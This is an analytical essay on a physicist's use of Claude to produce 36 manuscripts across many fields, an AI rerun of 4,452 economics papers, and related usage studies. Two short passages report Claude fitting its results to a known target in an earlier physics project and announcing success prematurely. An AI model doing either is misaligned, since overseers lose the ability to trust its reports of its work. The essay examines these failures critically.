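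Gene conversion explains 95% of the departures from the standard model, but if that model was already nearly right for most pairs, this is 95% of a small error. The published accounts don't give the total size of the error, which matters as much as the percentage. The 5.7 billion pairs are also less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 226 copies of each non-sex chromosome, in one population, and neighbouring pairs share much of their history.

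Other processes can look like gene conversion at short distances. If the same mutation happens twice, it can produce the fourth combination without recombination. A mistake in working out which of a person's two chromosomes carries a mutation can do the same, and this is especially difficult to work out for rare mutations. The attribution to gene conversion therefore depends on how well Claude's analysis excludes these alternatives. It would help to repeat the analysis in other populations and compare its results with gene conversions that geneticists have observed directly in families.

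As early as 2001, geneticists proposed gene conversion as the reason for unexpectedly weak associations between neighbouring human mutations, and they have since estimated its rate from both population data and families. DeepTech深科技 therefore overstates how new the idea is when it says the finding is important because almost all classical analyses of linked mutations, from the history of ancient populations to the search for disease genes, had ignored gene conversion. The new claim, if it holds up, is that this one process accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy.

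The practical effect will depend on the distance between mutations. Studies that look for disease genes often use associations across many thousands of DNA letters, where the formula above gives gene conversion little influence. Methods that reconstruct population history from closely spaced mutations are at greater risk of error, because they could count gene conversions as crossovers.

### What the experts added

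O'Dwyer and Desai both accepted the mathematics but changed the question. O'Dwyer found a better use for Claude's calculation. Desai's suggestion required new tools and different data, and it replaced a sample of 730,000 people with one of 113. Claude had used the largest database available, but that database covered only protein-coding DNA, which leaves out most of the genome, and Desai's question needed closely spaced mutations from all of it.

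The experts also knew what their colleagues already believed, which is hard to learn from citation counts. But some of this knowledge was in print. Claude could have read that Amazonian forests change faster than neutral theory predicts, or that geneticists had measured selection on human genes in 2005. It could also have found O'Dwyer's interest in life histories. Schwartz might have gotten some of the same criticism by asking a second model to argue that each result was already known. He reports no such test, so his experience shows that the experts were useful but not that they were necessary.

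Choosing the next question would be harder to delegate to a model. A model that predicted the ecologists would be unimpressed would still have had to identify the remainder as worth studying and life histories as a promising way to explain it. For problems chosen because they suit the model, most of the scientific judgement went into choosing the next question.

The experts became Schwartz's collaborators, so their approval is less independent than a referee's would be. A biologist who has helped choose a question has a stake in the answer. Zinner reports that all the manuscripts, including the ecology model, are still undergoing "exploration and verification".

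### Projects without an expert

Nobody knows how often a project would have gone wrong without an expert. If going wrong means answering a question that specialists find dull, the rate would probably have been high. Zinner reports that in almost every project outside physics, a correct result became interesting only after an expert helped steer it. There is little reason to think Claude chose better questions in projects that no expert steered, such as the companion paper on the Voynich manuscript, which Schwartz wrote alone.

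The rate of false results is harder to estimate. Schwartz's experts seem to have found few technical errors, but he doesn't report how many projects they examined or how closely. Even if 26% of projects contained a mistake, ten experts who each checked one project and never missed a mistake would still find none about one time in twenty. If they could miss some, the true error rate could be higher.

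The experts could easily have missed some errors. An ecologist can tell that a turnover rate is plausible without checking the program that produced it, and ecologists scrutinize a factor of 4.5 less when it confirms what they already believe. In March, after supervising Claude on a single physics paper, Schwartz concluded that expertise in the field was "essential for evaluating its accuracy". Even though he was working in his own specialty and reading closely, he took a long time to find the error in the central formula.

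The exact methods in BootLoops make some mistakes less likely than they were in March, but they don't help if Claude misreads a column in a census file or chooses the wrong model of ancestry. Schwartz already tests his search programs by planting known solutions. He could measure the remaining risk in a similar way, by planting realistic errors in some of the manuscripts, sending those manuscripts to specialists who haven't worked on them, and counting how many of the errors they find.

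## Re-running 4,452 published economics papers

For his largest study, Schwartz worked with two economists, Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Jesse Shapiro of Harvard. Their involvement made the project less likely than his early work on forests and genes to answer a question that researchers in the field found uninteresting. The three had a language model repeat the calculations behind 4,452 published economics articles and compare the results with the printed numbers. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, about 78%, but it is unclear what a flag means.

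### Replication packages

A replication package contains the data and code behind an article, usually with instructions for running them. Several economics journals have required such packages for many years. The American Economic Association publishes one of the five journals in the study, and its data editor mentions experience with more than 1,700 packages in the talk *Reproducibility in an AI World*.

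Reproducing a result means getting the same number from the same data. Replicating it usually means finding the same effect in new data, which is a much harder test. Despite their name, replication packages mainly help with reproducing results.

Schwartz and colleagues downloaded every available package for articles published since 2000 in the top five general-interest economics journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Coverage begins in 2000 for the *American Economic Review* but only in 2009 for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Many earlier large reproducibility studies covered dozens or hundreds of articles, because someone had to get each package to run. In February 2026, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* predicted that a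 replication project that used to take years might take one graduate student a summer.

### From the old code to a new analysis

Suppose an article reports that a training programme raised workers' earnings by 4.2%. The model reads the article and ports its code to open languages, since economists often write for commercial programs such as Stata and Matlab. It then runs the new version and compares the output with the printed tables. It flags a discrepancy if the result is, say, 3.9%. A result of 4.2% is evidence that the model has understood the original method, which the remaining steps require.

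Next, the model removes small parts of the data to see whether the 4.2% depends on a few workers. It looks for a faster or more accurate way to do the calculation. Finally, it proposes a further analysis that keeps the article's assumptions, such as how long the gain in earnings lasted.

| Finding | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy with a printed number | 3,460 of 4,452 | 78% |
| Better programming of the same method | 1,535 of 4,452 | 34% |
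| Better mathematical method | 1,324 of 4,452 | 30% |
| Calculation more than ten times faster | 496 of 4,452 | 11% |
| New extension of the analysis | 923 of 4,452 | 21% |
| An estimate changes by more than 100% without one unit of data | 963 of 1,908 | 50% |

These counts are provisional. When a problem with one article leads the researchers to improve the workflow, they apply the improvement to all the others. In September they had nearly finished the values in the articles themselves, but not those in the appendices. They call the workflow open source, but they had not yet released it publicly when the paper appeared.

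### How 78% can be a small problem

Economics articles contain a lot of numbers, and one mismatch is enough for a flag. If an article prints $k$ numbers and each has an independent chance $q$ of not matching, the chance of at least one mismatch is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If a paper has 150 numbers and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 78%, assuming errors are independent. The headline figure is therefore what we would expect if 99% of the numbers in economics papers were right. This is only a rough guide, because one wrong variable can spoil a whole table, so real mismatches tend to cluster.

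Studies that count claims are more reassuring. In *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026) had researchers check 110 articles from leading journals and found that over 85% of the published claims were reproducible. This is consistent with the 78%, since an article whose main claims are reproducible can still have a wrong digit in an appendix table.

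Schwartz and colleagues' headline count doesn't separate trivial flags from serious ones. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes the best available indication of the split, a separate exercise by *The Economist* and the research-checking company Refine. Refine picked 100 papers at random from those the top five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them, and a person then looked over the serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Many of the other problems concerned interpretation or tables that didn't match the text.

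If the one-in-ten rate also held for the 4,452 articles, about 445 would have a grave error. That would be serious for economics, but it is far fewer than 3,460. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 100 papers, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Those papers were also all recent, and Refine checked for a wider range of faults than a rerun can find.

### Faults in the port

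A flag can also come from a mistake in the port. The formula above also applies to the model's errors. If every article had no errors and the port got one number in a hundred wrong, the workflow would still flag 78% of articles with 150 numbers.

Cunningham (2026), in *Claude Code 31*, compared six software packages for an estimator that economists use when places adopt a policy at different times. The packages gave different answers with the same data and the same specification. If an article used one package and the port used another, their results could therefore differ even if the article contained no mistake.

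Checking a port by reading it is hard work. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, report that coding agents scored 77 to 81% on the test the World Bank economists use to hire research assistants, but wrote complex code and left the reasons for their choices unclear. They also cite a benchmark of econometric tasks in which agents got 79% of the results right, and 97% when they could test and correct their code. Even at 97%, if each article needed 20 such tasks and errors were independent, 46% of articles would have at least one wrong result. Porting should be easier than writing code from scratch because the model has the original code to follow and a published result to match.

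The printed answer is useful, but an agent could adjust its results to match it, as Claude did with a known target in the March physics project. This would hide real discrepancies, so the workflow could miss errors as well as report false ones.

The clearest way to locate a fault is to also run the original code in its original software. If the result matches the printed number, the port is wrong. If it matches the port's number, either the printed number is wrong or the package doesn't contain the code that produced it. Where the original software isn't available, economists could check a random sample of flags by hand. A sample of 200 would give the rate of false alarms to within about seven percentage points, which would be useful because Schwartz and colleagues don't state this rate alongside their headline counts.

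Recent work on AI checkers concentrates on the opposite error, missing real mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measures recall, the share of known errors in policy-evaluation papers that an AI system detects. By July 2026, the best system had reached 99% recall on papers with a single error. Recall was around 30% eighteen months earlier. A checker could reach 100% recall by flagging every number, so high recall doesn't mean that the flags are right. Precision, the share of flags that are right, matters more to an economist whose article is on the list.

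*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025) provides some experimental evidence on whether people should do the checking. It studied 288 researchers in 103 randomly assigned teams. Teams without AI reproduced results as often as teams with AI assistance, and both did much better than teams that gave an AI only minimal guidance. But the experiment took place in January 2025 or earlier, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about the current workflow.

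### A checker that uses no AI

Daniel Lakens's program Metacheck avoids porting by running the shared code as it is and comparing its output with the numbers in the manuscript (*Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck*, The 20% Statistician, 2026). The reproducibility check follows fixed rules, uses no language model, and looks for common faults such as missing data files, renamed files, and paths that exist only on the author's computer.

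Lakens demonstrated it on two versions of a small classroom study of the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name a word's ink colour when it spells a different colour. In the good version, the code computes every number in the text. He deliberately damaged the other by typing in results by hand, leaving in a data point that the reported analysis had excluded, omitting some calculations and making the code crash before the last analysis. These faults serve the same purpose as the known solutions that Schwartz plants in his searches.

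A mismatch in Metacheck can't come from a faulty translation, which is a big advantage over the economics workflow. But the program is built for R and Python, and by default it stops each script after ten minutes. Many economics packages use Stata, and some run for days. Metacheck looks most useful for authors who want to fix a package before they publish it. A language model is better suited to thousands of old packages in several languages that no one will go back and tidy, provided someone measures its false alarms.

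### Results that depend on one observation

Schwartz and colleagues applied a sensitivity test to 1,908 articles; its inventors had demonstrated it on nine. In 963 of the 1,908, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. This seems alarming because a change that large can turn a gain into a loss.

Some of these estimates may have been too uncertain to support a conclusion in the first place. Suppose 100 households gained an average of \$2, and one of them gained \$500. Without that household, the other 99 lost an average of \$3.03, a change of about 250%. The standard error of the original average, its typical error from sampling, is at least \$5, so no careful economist would have relied on the \$2 gain. Whenever removing one observation changes a plain average by more than 100%, the average was less than one standard error from zero.

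Regressions are more vulnerable because a single extreme observation can change the result. If one country has a far higher tax rate than the others, it can determine the slope of a line almost alone, and removing it can overturn an estimate that looked statistically significant. The count of 963 doesn't show how many articles have this more serious problem. The human checks by Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues are more informative here because the researchers specifically tested significant estimates. When they varied the analysis, 72% stayed significant.

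### Faster code and new analyses

The speed-ups are easier to trust than the flags, because anyone can time two programs and compare their answers. The model achieved them through reimplementation or reformulation. Reimplementation keeps the method but programs it better, for example by processing a whole column of data at once instead of row by row. Reformulation replaces the method with one that mathematicians or computer scientists already know to be faster, more accurate or both.

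A simple job-search model, again invented, shows how a reformulation works. A worker can keep a job that pays 0.6 or take a new offer, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An economist might simulate 10,000 offers and average the better of the two wages, with a typical error of about 0.001. The exact answer takes one line:

$$0.6\times0.6+\int_{0.6}^{1}x\,dx=0.36+0.32=0.68.$$

An economist fitting such a model to data may repeat this step millions of times, so replacing the simulation saves a lot of computing and removes the noise.

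Reimplementations, which improved the programming, helped in slightly more articles overall, but reformulations, which improved the mathematics, produced more of the large gains. Reformulations improved performance more than tenfold in 308 articles, compared with 252 for reimplementations. This comparison is relevant to whether Claude's successes come from broad knowledge or fast programming, and it provides some of the best systematic support for Schwartz's argument about untapped knowledge. However, a known method needn't come from a distant field.

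The practical benefit is limited for an article already in print. The main beneficiaries are researchers who reuse the code and anyone who wants to test a result under many assumptions when each run used to take a day.

The 923 extensions are the hardest results to value. Schwartz and colleagues describe them as potentially useful and consistent with each article's goals and assumptions. An extension can meet both conditions and still be one the original authors tried and dropped as dull. In another experiment in the passage Cowen quotes, AI-written economics papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas rather than their execution. Economists would have to read a sample of the extensions to find out how many they would want to publish.

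### When the code is right and the data are wrong

A package can also reproduce perfectly and still support a false conclusion. *Trust in data* (Bishop, 2026) illustrates this with a 2020 study by Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, who later became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They asked whether NIH-funded biomedical research used newer ideas than other biomedical research, and measured how new an article's ideas were by the age of the words in its title and abstract.

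When Bishop looked inside the study's package, she found that the data for an article about the sexual partnerships of African-American crack smokers included words such as "customer" and "close friend", but she couldn't find "crack" or "cocaine" anywhere in the database. The study also counted a word once for every combination of idea category and journal category it belonged to, so eight words and phrases from this article became 22 entries. Rerunning the code would reproduce these choices, so to object to them, a checker would have to ask whether the words really represent the article's ideas.

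Problems often arise before the final analysis. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 psychology articles. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. If a package contains only the final dataset, a language model can't check how the authors cleaned it.

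These hidden choices can matter as much as chance. Pörtner's *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* describes 146 research teams that estimated the same effect. Their estimates often varied about as much as sampling error alone would produce, and the estimates were closer when the organisers restricted how teams could clean and prepare the data. If the two sources of error are equal and independent, the total error is $\sqrt2$ times the sampling error. An estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero, which normally counts as significant, would then be only 1.8 of these larger standard errors from zero.

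A stricter test would rebuild the results from the original sources and then check them against new data. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Muravyev that used a language model to rebuild the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases, and re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original period. Testing on later data can expose a pattern that arose by chance, which rerunning a replication package cannot do. This is much harder for an article about a single experiment or historical event, because there may be no later data.

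### Responses from economists and journals

Economists have said little about the study in public. Tyler Cowen posted the abstract on 1 October (Cowen 2026, *Merging LLMs and economics research*) and added only that in some cases the paper itself will eventually fade into the background. None of the five journals is known to have responded as of early December 2026.

Their silence may partly reflect the work involved. If answering the flags took half a day per article, 3,460 articles would need about seven years of full-time work. Journals would first want to know which flags are serious, and AI may not be able to identify those. In the passage Cowen quotes, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University finds that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw in economic theory, but can't yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one.

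The top journals also rarely retract articles. *Performing the Social Sciences* (Ansell 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of four retractions ever in the five journals, before the *American Economic Review* retracted another article in December. Most discrepancies would call for a correction rather than a retraction, and many for neither. Authors can best sort the discrepancies flagged in their own articles, since they know their code and can often tell in minutes whether a mismatch is a typing error, an old version of a file or a real mistake.

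## The 36 manuscripts taken together

The economics study is one of 36 manuscripts in 18 fields that Schwartz and 19 collaborators finished with Claude in three months, an average of one every two and a half days. They started from about 400 candidate problems.

### What the collection contains

In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz cites 18 manuscripts by title, 17 of which are companion papers. The other, the proof about random walks, was unfinished and so may not be one of the 36. Press accounts describe five more projects. The table groups all 23 by subject. For the five from press accounts, it lists known collaborators, but there may be other authors.

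| Subject (manuscripts) | Authors | What they do or claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman integrals (4) | Schwartz | Thirty exact formulas, fifteen of them new; memory forecasts for large reductions | Preprints |
| String theory (1) | Schwartz | Complete lists of allowed fluxes | Preprint |
| Random walks (1) | Elkies, Grimm, Schwartz | No formula of the expected kind exists | In preparation on 1 October |
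| Computer arithmetic (1) | Schwartz | Guaranteed digits, or no answer | Preprint |
| Evolutionary trees (2) | Schwartz, Edwards, Lewis | Exact evidence for very small trees | Preprints |
| Mixture models (1) | Schwartz, Sen | Exact evidence for the number of populations | Preprint |
| Gene bursting (1) | Schwartz, Hemberg | Burst rates with bounded rounding error | Preprint |
| Population genetics (2) | Schwartz, Desai | Exact spectrum of selected mutations; gene conversion explains most departures from the standard model | Preprints |
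| Early atmosphere (1) | Schwartz, Johnston | The rise of oxygen from a minimal model | Preprint |
| Clinical trials (1) | Schwartz | Exact error rates for published designs | Preprint |
| Medicare stars and ozone (2) | Schwartz | Official numbers recalculated exactly | Preprints |
| Disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript (2) | Schwartz | Evidence for shared authorship; tests of proposed readings | Preprints |
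| Forest ecology (1) | Schwartz, O'Dwyer | A minimal model of tree life histories | Preprint |
| Economics (1) | Schwartz, Andrews, Shapiro | Reruns of 4,452 articles | Working paper |
| Sunspots (1) | Not reported | Sunspots age | Preprint |
| Word stress (1) | Not reported | Stress rules of 6,072 languages | Preprint |

The table leaves out 13 or 14 of the 36 manuscripts, including any on cosmology, which DeepTech深科技 lists among the 18 fields. The statuses follow WATTBA's *Natuurkundige laat AI rekenmethodes tussen vakgebieden uitwisselen*, a Dutch news article that describes all 36 as preprints awaiting peer review and adds that checks on some of them are continuing. As of early December there are no known acceptances, corrections or withdrawals, but that means little after two months because many journals take longer to return the first referees' reports.

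### Sunspots, early oxygen and word stress

Three of the projects have little to do with the rest. Sunspots are dark, magnetic patches on the Sun that last from hours to months. According to WATTBA, the team took every sunspot on record since 1874 and applied survival analysis, which doctors and demographers use to study death rates. The method is based on the hazard, the chance that something which has lasted until a given day ends on that day:

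$$h(t)=\frac{\text{spots that vanish on day }t}{\text{spots still present at the start of day }t}.$$

The team found that the hazard rises with age. In that sense sunspots grow old, as people do.

Survival analysis suits these records because the Sun's rotation carries each spot out of view from Earth after about two weeks at most, and for most of the period since 1874 nobody could see what happened to spots on the far side. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study early. They count each patient for as long as that patient was observed, and the same rule works for spots.

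A mixture of fragile and durable spots couldn't by itself produce the rising hazard the team found, because mixing makes the hazard fall. Suppose half of all spots have a 50% chance of vanishing each day and half have a 10% chance. The overall hazard is 30% on the first day but only 24% on the second, because more of the durable spots survive. The rise may not surprise solar physicists, who have long known that spots shrink as they decay and so would expect an old spot to be nearer its end than a young one.

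The manuscript on early oxygen, which Schwartz wrote with the Earth scientist David Johnston, concerns the Great Oxidation. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen went from a trace in the atmosphere to a lasting part of it. Geologists want to know why the change came when it did and why it was so large. One common type of explanation is a tipping point, which an invented equation can illustrate. Let $x$ be the amount of oxygen and $s$ the rate at which living things supply it:

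$$\frac{dx}{dt}=s-(x^3-6x^2+10x).$$

The bracket is the rate of loss. When the supply $s$ is 4, oxygen can settle at either 0.59 or 3.41. If it starts at the lower level and $s$ slowly increases, it rises gradually to about 1.18. With a tiny further increase, past $s=5.09$, the lower level no longer exists and oxygen triples to about 3.63.

*The Great Oxidation from a minimal ocean-atmosphere model* implies by its title that a very simple model is enough to produce the event, though the real model is different. A very simple model has the advantage of few quantities to adjust until the answer comes out right, but geologists can easily point to something it leaves out.

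The third project is a database of where words are stressed. Finnish stresses the first syllable and Polish usually the second-to-last, while in English the position varies. With 6,072 languages, it would cover most of the roughly 7,000 in the world. The *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a standard reference, maps fixed stress for about 500. For many small languages the only description is short or old, so linguists will want to know which entries come from a detailed study and which from a passing remark. Checking a few hundred at random against the original grammars would give a usable estimate of the error rate.

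### Who wrote them

Schwartz is the sole author of 11 of the 18 manuscripts he cites, and he wrote the other seven with specialists in the subject. Of the 11, four are about Feynman integrals, one is about string theory and one is about ball arithmetic, all subjects in which he is an expert or close to one. The other five, on clinical trials, Medicare, ozone, disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript, have no specialist author.

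Specialists may have seen some of the manuscripts. In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz thanks 23 people for "advice and collaboration" but doesn't say who did which, or on which projects. They include the linguist Joe Pater, who may have helped with the stress database. The manuscripts and press accounts link 11 of the 19 collaborators to specific projects.

Schwartz's own time was also limited. If he worked eight hours a day for 90 days, he had 720 hours, or 20 per manuscript, and that time also had to cover building the toolkit and considering the candidates he dropped. Supervising the March paper, which was in his own field, took him 50 to 60 hours. His collaborators also put in time, and the newer model probably needed less correction, but he is unlikely to have checked most of the 36 as closely as he checked the March paper.

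According to WATTBA, Schwartz found that Claude tends to announce success too early, so he made it keep explaining its results until he believed them. This would catch a claim that Claude can't defend when questioned. It is less useful against a mistake that Claude can explain convincingly, especially outside physics.

### How 400 candidates became 36 manuscripts

Little is known about how Schwartz and his collaborators chose the 36 manuscripts. WATTBA reports that he and experts picked the most interesting of the 400, but doesn't explain why the other 364 or so dropped out.

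What the 9% yield means depends on why the other 364 candidates did not become manuscripts. Some may already have been solved, and others may have been too hard, correct but dull, or unfinished by October. If Claude listed most of them in an afternoon and nobody pursued them, the 9% doesn't measure how reliable the method is. If Claude worked seriously on all 400, scientists who copy the approach should expect about one manuscript for every eleven candidates.

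OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics preprints on 6 October had a similar yield. The company reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). But those were open problems that mathematicians had already stated, so it was fairly clear what would count as success. OpenAI reported full solutions for 63% of the 372, which gives a yield of about 6% if only those count. The company had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Yields depend so much on the list of problems and the definition of success that the match with Schwartz's 9% is probably a coincidence.

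OpenAI disclosed little about its failures either. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Schwartz could do better with fairly little effort by publishing the list of 400 with a line on what happened to each. Other scientists would learn which kinds of links tend to fail and could avoid repeating attempts that have already failed.

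The missing list matters more for some claims than for others. A formula that agrees with an independent calculation to thirty digits is no less convincing if 300 other attempts failed. Selection is a bigger problem for statistical findings. If researchers test 400 false hypotheses at the usual 5% level, about 20 will look like discoveries. Most of the known manuscripts don't depend on a single test of that kind. The work on disputed authorship is more vulnerable to selection, because there are many texts to try and many ways to model them.

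It also matters who did the choosing. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists, which is a good reason not to let Claude choose alone.

However, the scientists in the study were also biased toward ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. If the experts who went through Schwartz's 400 candidates had similar tastes, they may have passed over some of the strangest links, which were the best reason to use a model that knows every field. Evans also found that no model proposed a null hypothesis, such as that two things are unrelated, without prompting, so a list of candidates from Claude probably contains few of them.

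### What the number 36 measures

The 36 manuscripts show that one physicist with a language model and willing colleagues can produce papers in many fields very quickly, which would have been hard to believe before 2026. The total doesn't establish how many are right, or how many answer questions people already had.

The number of manuscripts isn't a good measure of the amount of work. The 18 that Schwartz cites cover about 14 subjects. Three present the same thirty integrals from different angles, and a fourth describes software for such calculations. Two more concern exact evidence for evolutionary trees, and one of these is about the program that computes it. A different author might have combined these into fewer papers.

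But the total can also understate the work. DeepTech深科技 reports that solving one of the hardest Feynman integrals is often enough for a doctoral thesis, and that Schwartz and Claude worked through all thirty in a few weeks. Not all thirty are that hard, but the fifteen new ones could be worth more to physicists than several of the other manuscripts combined.

### Untried links and the work of refereeing them

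Georgia Channing of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, told the magazine *Science* that physicists rarely spend months reading linguistics, for example, to look for methods. WATTBA, which reports the remark, gives this as the reason methods rarely cross between fields. The remark supports Schwartz's premise that many useful links go untried, and it comes from someone outside Anthropic. But Channing was describing how physicists spend their time, so it isn't evidence that any of the 36 manuscripts is good. The best-known judgements of individual manuscripts come from O'Dwyer and Desai, who both became collaborators.

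Getting more independent judgements will take referees' time, which is already scarce. In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya (2026) describes peer review as in crisis and AI as a possible solution with its own problems. Journals can easily absorb 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, which is only two per field, but they would struggle if many people followed Schwartz's example. A thousand scientists working at his pace would produce 144,000 manuscripts a year.

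Papers like these are also harder than usual to referee, because few people know both fields. An editor handling a paper that applies methods from particle physics to evolutionary trees would probably have to find one referee for the method and another for the question.

Computer checks would reduce referees' work on the manuscripts about integrals, ozone, Medicare and clinical trials. They would help much less with the two papers on disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript, where the main doubt is about the statistical models. Schwartz wrote those two papers alone, so a referee may be the first specialist to examine either argument in detail. A journal could reasonably ask him to find a co-author from the field before sending either one out for review.

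## Evidence from other scientists, usage data and controlled tests

Schwartz's manuscripts have not yet been peer reviewed, but other people have used the same generation of models, and their results give some idea of whether his account holds beyond his own projects.

### The nine-loop calculation

Matt von Hippel issued his challenge to AI companies in a blog post of 7 August, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026). He listed some of the biggest open problems in scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. He wrote that he would start to worry when an AI solved one of them with the computing power an academic can get. One problem on the list was the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force, to try out new methods.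 Each further loop makes the calculated amplitude more precise.

The apparent obstacle was the amount of computing. At $L$ loops, the formula consists of words of $2L$ letters from an alphabet of nine, like the two-letter words for the triangle diagram but much longer. At nine loops there are

$$9^{18}\approx1.5\times10^{17}$$

possible words, and every extra loop multiplies the number by 81. Physical constraints remove most of them, but the work still grows steeply. Lance Dixon's group at SLAC and Stanford University needed twelve years to get from three loops to eight.

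Before the end of August, two physicists at Anthropic told von Hippel that Claude had done the nine-loop calculation. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026) reports that they ran the public model Fable 5.1 in Claude Science with one prompt describing the problem, and after that only asked for a progress report every few hours. The model worked for several days, using the bootstrap method that Dixon and others had developed for this theory. It did the whole calculation by two independent routes, at a cost of \$1,000 to \$2,000 each, and the two results matched in all of the nonzero coefficients, of which there were more than 100,000. Dixon then verified the result, and the files are public.

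Dixon's check is stronger evidence than the agreement between the two routes, because one model could have made the same error in both. It is harder to confirm how little guidance Claude had. Von Hippel wrote on his blog, 4gravitons, that he hadn't seen the logs. Anthropic paid him for his guest post about the result, though he says he charged roughly his usual rate for journalism and kept control of the message. He found the story believable partly because Anthropic had used a public model, so other scientists would soon notice if the company had exaggerated.

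The problem was only partly Claude-shaped. It took a lot of programming and the answer was easy to check, but the method came from the field that had the problem, so there was no neglected link between fields for Claude to find. Von Hippel had expected the calculation to need so much computing that someone would have to invent a new technique, but nobody had to. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Claude mainly saved expert labour, since at least 90% of the computing bill was for running Claude rather than the calculation, and a person writing the code would have needed about a tenth of the computing power.

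The result counts against one of Schwartz's premises, that models are poor at keeping to a goal through a long project. Opus 4.5 had needed constant correction in December, whereas Fable 5.1 kept going for days. Some of the improvement must come from the newer model, but the bootstrap also helps, because a wrong candidate breaks a rule the model can test itself. In the March project, by contrast, a wrong formula agreed with the known answer.

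### What scientists use AI for

One calculation can't show what scientists in general get from the models. Anthropic's November usage study covers far more people, but it measures what they ask for, not what they discover. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, describes the method for Korean readers. The study sampled 207,049 research sessions on personal plans in August and September 2026, with 128,914 in the general Claude applications and 78,135 in Claude Code. To protect privacy, a language model read each session and kept only labels for the field, subfield and research task. The labels came from a list of 7,262 tasks that a language model had also helped build.

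On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels, the classifier identified the field correctly 83% of the time and the task 69% of the time. The results for individual tasks are rough, but those for broad categories are more reliable. When the economists kept only the sessions with the highest classifier confidence, their correlations changed by no more than 0.04.

| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
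|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The most common task in both products was drafting a manuscript. The differences between fields are larger. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. Chemists and medical researchers, who spend much of their time in laboratories or with patients, account for a smaller share of Claude use than of researchers.

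The economists had a language model score how well AI could in theory do each task. Scientists used Claude two to four times as much on the top-scoring fifth of tasks as their time spent on those tasks would predict, and hardly at all on the lowest-scoring fifth. Part of this pattern is unsurprising because most of the lowest-scoring fifth is physical work. A comparison limited to work at a computer would better test Schwartz's claim that the mismatch is mental as well as physical.

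The study also surveyed 528 researchers, who rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as the most important parts of their work but use Claude relatively little for either. This fits the mismatch Schwartz describes between what scientists want and what AI is good at. But counting sessions can understate the value of conversations about ideas, since one short conversation might set the direction of a year's work while fixing a plot takes ten.

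Data gathering is also the part that limits how much faster research can go. If AI did everything else instantly and gathering data took as long as before, research would speed up by at most

$$\frac{1}{0.286}\approx3.5\text{ times.}$$

This is an average across fields, and some data gathering only requires downloading files. The study also includes scenarios, which its economists don't present as forecasts. In these scenarios, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI and rises by up to 15 or 16 times if AI takes over every step that isn't physical.

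OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by Liao and colleagues, found a somewhat different pattern in over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, so the other two thirds didn't necessarily go unchecked.

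Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, not limited to science. People usually decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Schwartz's experience is similar. He got a full paper out of Claude in his own field, but needed O'Dwyer and Desai to get good questions in theirs.

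Most social scientists hadn't tried working this way by the spring. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81% had tried AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. Tenured professors were less than half as likely as doctoral students and postdocs to use agents, so Schwartz is an unusual user. These figures are probably too high for the time, because the survey recruited people for a study that offered free Claude accounts. Adoption has probably risen since.

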